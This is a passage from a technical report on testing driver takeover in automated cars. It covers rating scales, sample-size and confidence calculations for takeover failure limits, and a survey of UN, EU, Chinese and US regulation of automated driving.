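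| Tolerated failures | Fewer than 5 per cent of takeovers, with 95 per cent confidence |

The ratings come from a ten-point scale described in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*. A score of 1 is perfect, 2 to 3 is imprecision, 4 to 6 is error, 7 to 9 is endangerment and 10 is an uncontrollable event. Raters scored 45 videos of simulator takeovers, and their agreement averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One rater missed some of the relevant errors. The example therefore uses three raters and includes measurements that do not depend on anyone's judgement.

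A team could also measure how long the driver takes to settle into steady control, which *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls stabilization time. This would identify a driver who responds within two seconds but then weaves for the next ten.

A 5 per cent limit on driver failure is tolerable here only because the car has a fallback plan, so harm usually requires both the driver and the safe stop to fail. If the driver fails in at most 5 per cent of takeovers and the stop fails in at most 1 per cent of those cases, both fail in at most 0.05 per cent, or one takeover in 2,000. Demonstrating that directly would take about 5,990 drivers without a double failure. Demonstrating the two limits separately takes only 59 drivers and 299 stops, all successful, but the combined confidence is then at least 90 per cent instead of 95. The stops must also follow the kinds of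 failure that drivers actually produce, because a car that stops well when nobody touches the wheel may not do so when someone grabs it and lets go.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good designs. If a design's true failure rate is 1 per cent, well inside the limit, the chance that all 59 drivers succeed is 55 per cent. With 124 drivers and up to two failures allowed, the team can make the same claim about the 5 per cent limit, and the good design passes 87 per cent of the time. The team must not start with 59 drivers, see a failure and keep recruiting until the numbers look acceptable.

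### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation 185 contains no criterion of this kind. It is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, serves countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's approval system. Each country decides how much of that text to put into national law.

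Both texts rely on evidence that the manufacturer assembles. According to the co-chair of the group that drafted them, they give more weight to safety management, the safety case and reporting from cars in use than to strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An audited management system must cover the product's whole life, and test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

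In a safety case for T6, one claim might be that fewer than 5 per cent of buyers fail to take over at a planned exit. The argument would be the reasons for thinking the test drivers and the scenario represent real use, and the evidence would be the results from the 124 drivers. An auditor could then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that all the drivers had practised.

The draft global regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's March 2026 analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft does require immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded. A car that announced autonomous mode without entering it, as the Valencia prototype did in TC04, would breach that rule.

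The system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Letting manufacturers set the numbers for this general standard is defensible while designs differ so much, because a fixed time limit that suits one car could endanger the users of another. The risk is that a manufacturer tests people who find takeover easy, or sets a generous time limit, and still produces thorough documentation. Regulators could reduce that risk, without prescribing a design, by requiring manufacturers to state the sample, scenario and upper bound for every takeover claim.

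Some of the gaps are already on the agenda. The UK has listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed several changes to the takeover rules:

- A user would count as "suitably engaged" only if physically able to reach the controls and after responding appropriately to the transfer.
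- An early notice to prepare would not start the takeover procedure.
- The car would escalate its warnings if the user did not re-engage as expected.
- If time ran out, the car would end the procedure and carry out its fallback.

These resemble the preconditions, two-stage warning and time limit of a well-designed T6. The group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026, and its drafts are due by January 2029.

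Other rules already apply. UN Regulation 157 still governs Level 3 lane keeping. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 driver assistance and has separate chapters on validating the system and monitoring it in operation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from 24 March 2026. It covers safety management, traffic scenarios, virtual testing and the data that manufacturers must report from cars in use.

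China published a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a Level 3 user fails to take over, the car must manoeuvre itself into a minimal risk condition.

The United States relies more on reports filed after incidents. NHTSA is seeking to renew its incident reporting rules for three years, in a streamlined form that covers both automated driving and Level 2 systems. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and the human-machine interface, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

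GlobalAutoRegs lists the European Commission's October 2026 proposals to extend the UN's reporting rules. They include measurable definitions of reportable events, leading indicators and an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would have been useful in San Francisco during the power cut.
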